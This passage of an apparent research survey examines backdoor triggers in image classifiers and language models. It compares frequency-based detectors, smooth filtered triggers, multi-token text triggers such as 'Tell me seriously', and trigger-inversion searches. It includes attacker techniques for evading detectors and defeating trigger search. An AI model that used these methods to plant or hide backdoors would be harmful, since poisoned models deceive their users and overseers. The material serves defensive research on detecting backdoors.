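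A sparse trigger almost necessarily has strong high-frequency components, because a single changed pixel is an abrupt jump, and describing it takes waves of every frequency. Blended images also leave high-frequency traces, because combining two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels less alike.

The detector was a classifier trained on transformed images. Half were clean, and the other half had random blocks, noise, shadows or faint copies of other pictures added. It was not trained on any of the attacks in the test, but it caught an average of 98.5% of triggered images across three data sets. On CIFAR-10, the rates ranged from 90.5% for BadNets to 100% for an earlier trigger that limited the number of changed pixels. A similar detector that worked directly on the pixels caught 1.4% of the BadNets images and none of the images with the earlier trigger.

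The accuracy figures imply that the detector also flagged about 2.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images. If 1% of a training set were poisoned, roughly 70% of the flagged images would be clean. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 flagged more than 60% of clean German traffic signs until Zeng and colleagues adapted it using 100 clean signs. The adapted version caught only 46% of blended triggers.

Natural images vary little at high frequencies, so Wang and colleagues' theorem favours high-frequency triggers, which are also the ones this detector finds. An attacker who avoids high frequencies must use directions in which images vary more, where the theorem requires a longer trigger.

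Zeng and colleagues also designed such smooth triggers, by optimising a pattern while filtering out its high frequencies. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the trigger succeeded on 97.25% of images and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. Ordinary patches and pictures put through the same filter averaged 75.5% and lowered clean accuracy more. A smooth pattern changes gradually, so it must cover many pixels. An attacker therefore can't make a trigger both smooth and very sparse, though a sparse one may be faint enough to escape notice.

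The smooth trigger lost its advantage once the defender trained the detector further on images containing it. The detector then cut the attack's success rate to 19.7% and caught 89.4% of images with other filtered triggers it hadn't seen. Gao and colleagues didn't include a frequency test among their seven defences, so their results don't show whether one would catch their sparse, faint trigger.

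A defender can also try to ignore the trigger's appearance. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a detector that examines the written reasoning of models that answer questions about images. It checks how much the reasoning depends on the image and how the model's apparent belief develops. Detection remained high for logos 8 to 48 pixels wide and for other trigger shapes and positions. The method needs examples of the same model's reasoning on clean inputs.

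### One token or several at once

A one-token text trigger is the counterpart of a single-pixel image trigger. A trigger that requires several tokens together is still sparse, but each extra token makes it rarer and harder to find by search. Suppose each token appears in 1% of ordinary texts, independently of the others, and the model's vocabulary has 30,000 tokens.

| Tokens required | Share of ordinary texts that meet the condition | Sequences to try | Upper limit on the VC dimension |
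|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 30,000 | 14 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 900 million | 29 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 27 trillion | 44 |

The last column is the base-2 logarithm of the number of sequences, rounded down. It grows by about 15 with each added token, so a defender who has labelled examples needs only moderately more of them. A defender who has to find the trigger by trying sequences has 30,000 times as many to try with each added token. This fits Kaneko's experiment, in which a defender with labelled examples kept up with the attacker, but one who had to search mostly failed at ten strings.

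Searching for a trigger is much easier if parts of it have some effect on their own. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the trigger "Tell me seriously" made a small language model classify negative film reviews as positive. The search ranked all single tokens, kept the best 20, and extended them one token at a time, so it had to test about five million sequences instead of 27 trillion.

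"Seriously" was among the top five single tokens in all five poisoned models, which gave the search a starting point. The paper shows the full phrase among the top three sequences for two of the models. If the models had learned to respond only to the full phrase, no single token would have stood out, and the search would have had no starting point. An attacker can encourage a model to respond this way by adding training examples that contain only part of the phrase and have normal labels, as Kaneko did.

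In *Patronus* (2025), the search found single-token triggers more easily than whole-word triggers, which often consist of several tokens. It also found triggers the attacker hadn't intended. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies a backdoor that makes summaries too long, with triggers such as "seriously" and "Tell me seriously". The paper reports that its search was highly effective at recovering the trigger tokens, even without access to the training data.

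These searches rely on a narrow set of possible responses. *CSO-LLM* (2026), which extends the 2025 method, assumes that the model answers with one token from a fixed list, and describes open-ended text as the hardest case. The work on summaries relaxes this restriction somewhat, but only because the defender knows to measure length.

The number of tokens has much less effect on how well the backdoor works. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) compared triggers of different lengths on Amazon reviews and Twitter posts. Triggers of four and eight tokens worked best on the reviews, and triggers of one and eight tokens worked best on the posts. Success did not rise or fall steadily with length.

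### Which theorems concern sparse triggers?

Most of the theorems concern rarity or Euclidean length. Very few count the coordinates that a trigger changes.

| Result | Does the number of changed coordinates matter? | Does rarity matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Manoj and Blum's memorization capacity | No | Yes, because ordinary inputs must practically never meet the condition |
| Wang and colleagues' error bounds | No, only length and direction | Yes, because triggered inputs should fall where clean ones are rare |
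| Flynn and colleagues' formulas | No, only length and direction | Only indirectly, through low variance |
| Christiano and colleagues' defendability | No | Yes, through the limit ε |
| Goldwasser and colleagues' ReLU backdoor | Yes, because the trigger is a secret sparse direction | Yes, because common triggers would reduce clean accuracy |
| Kaneko's reconstruction theorem | No | Not for learning the condition, but rarity makes examples harder to find |
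| Partition-and-vote certificates | No | No |

The sparse directions in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* lie inside the network, so that theorem doesn't concern sparse triggers.

Sparsity helps a defender who can list the possible triggers, but the list quickly becomes too long as the number of pixels in the trigger grows. A 32-by-32 image has 1,024 single pixels to check, about 45 billion sets of four, and more than 10¹⁴⁰ sets of 100, the trigger size in Gao and colleagues' attack. For larger triggers, the defender needs a way to measure whether a search is getting closer to the trigger, and no theorem guarantees that a trained network will make this possible.

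A sparse trigger can also be common. In one of their 2026 experiments, Li and colleagues trained models to give long summaries when the request began with "Briefly" instead of "Tersely". Many synonyms of "briefly" then also produced summaries nearly as long as those the models wrote when asked to be verbose. Clean models showed a much weaker version of this effect. Honest users would set off this one-word trigger very often, so it is far too common for Christiano and colleagues' guarantee for rare triggers to apply. However, a tester who tried a few ordinary requests for a short summary would soon notice the problem.
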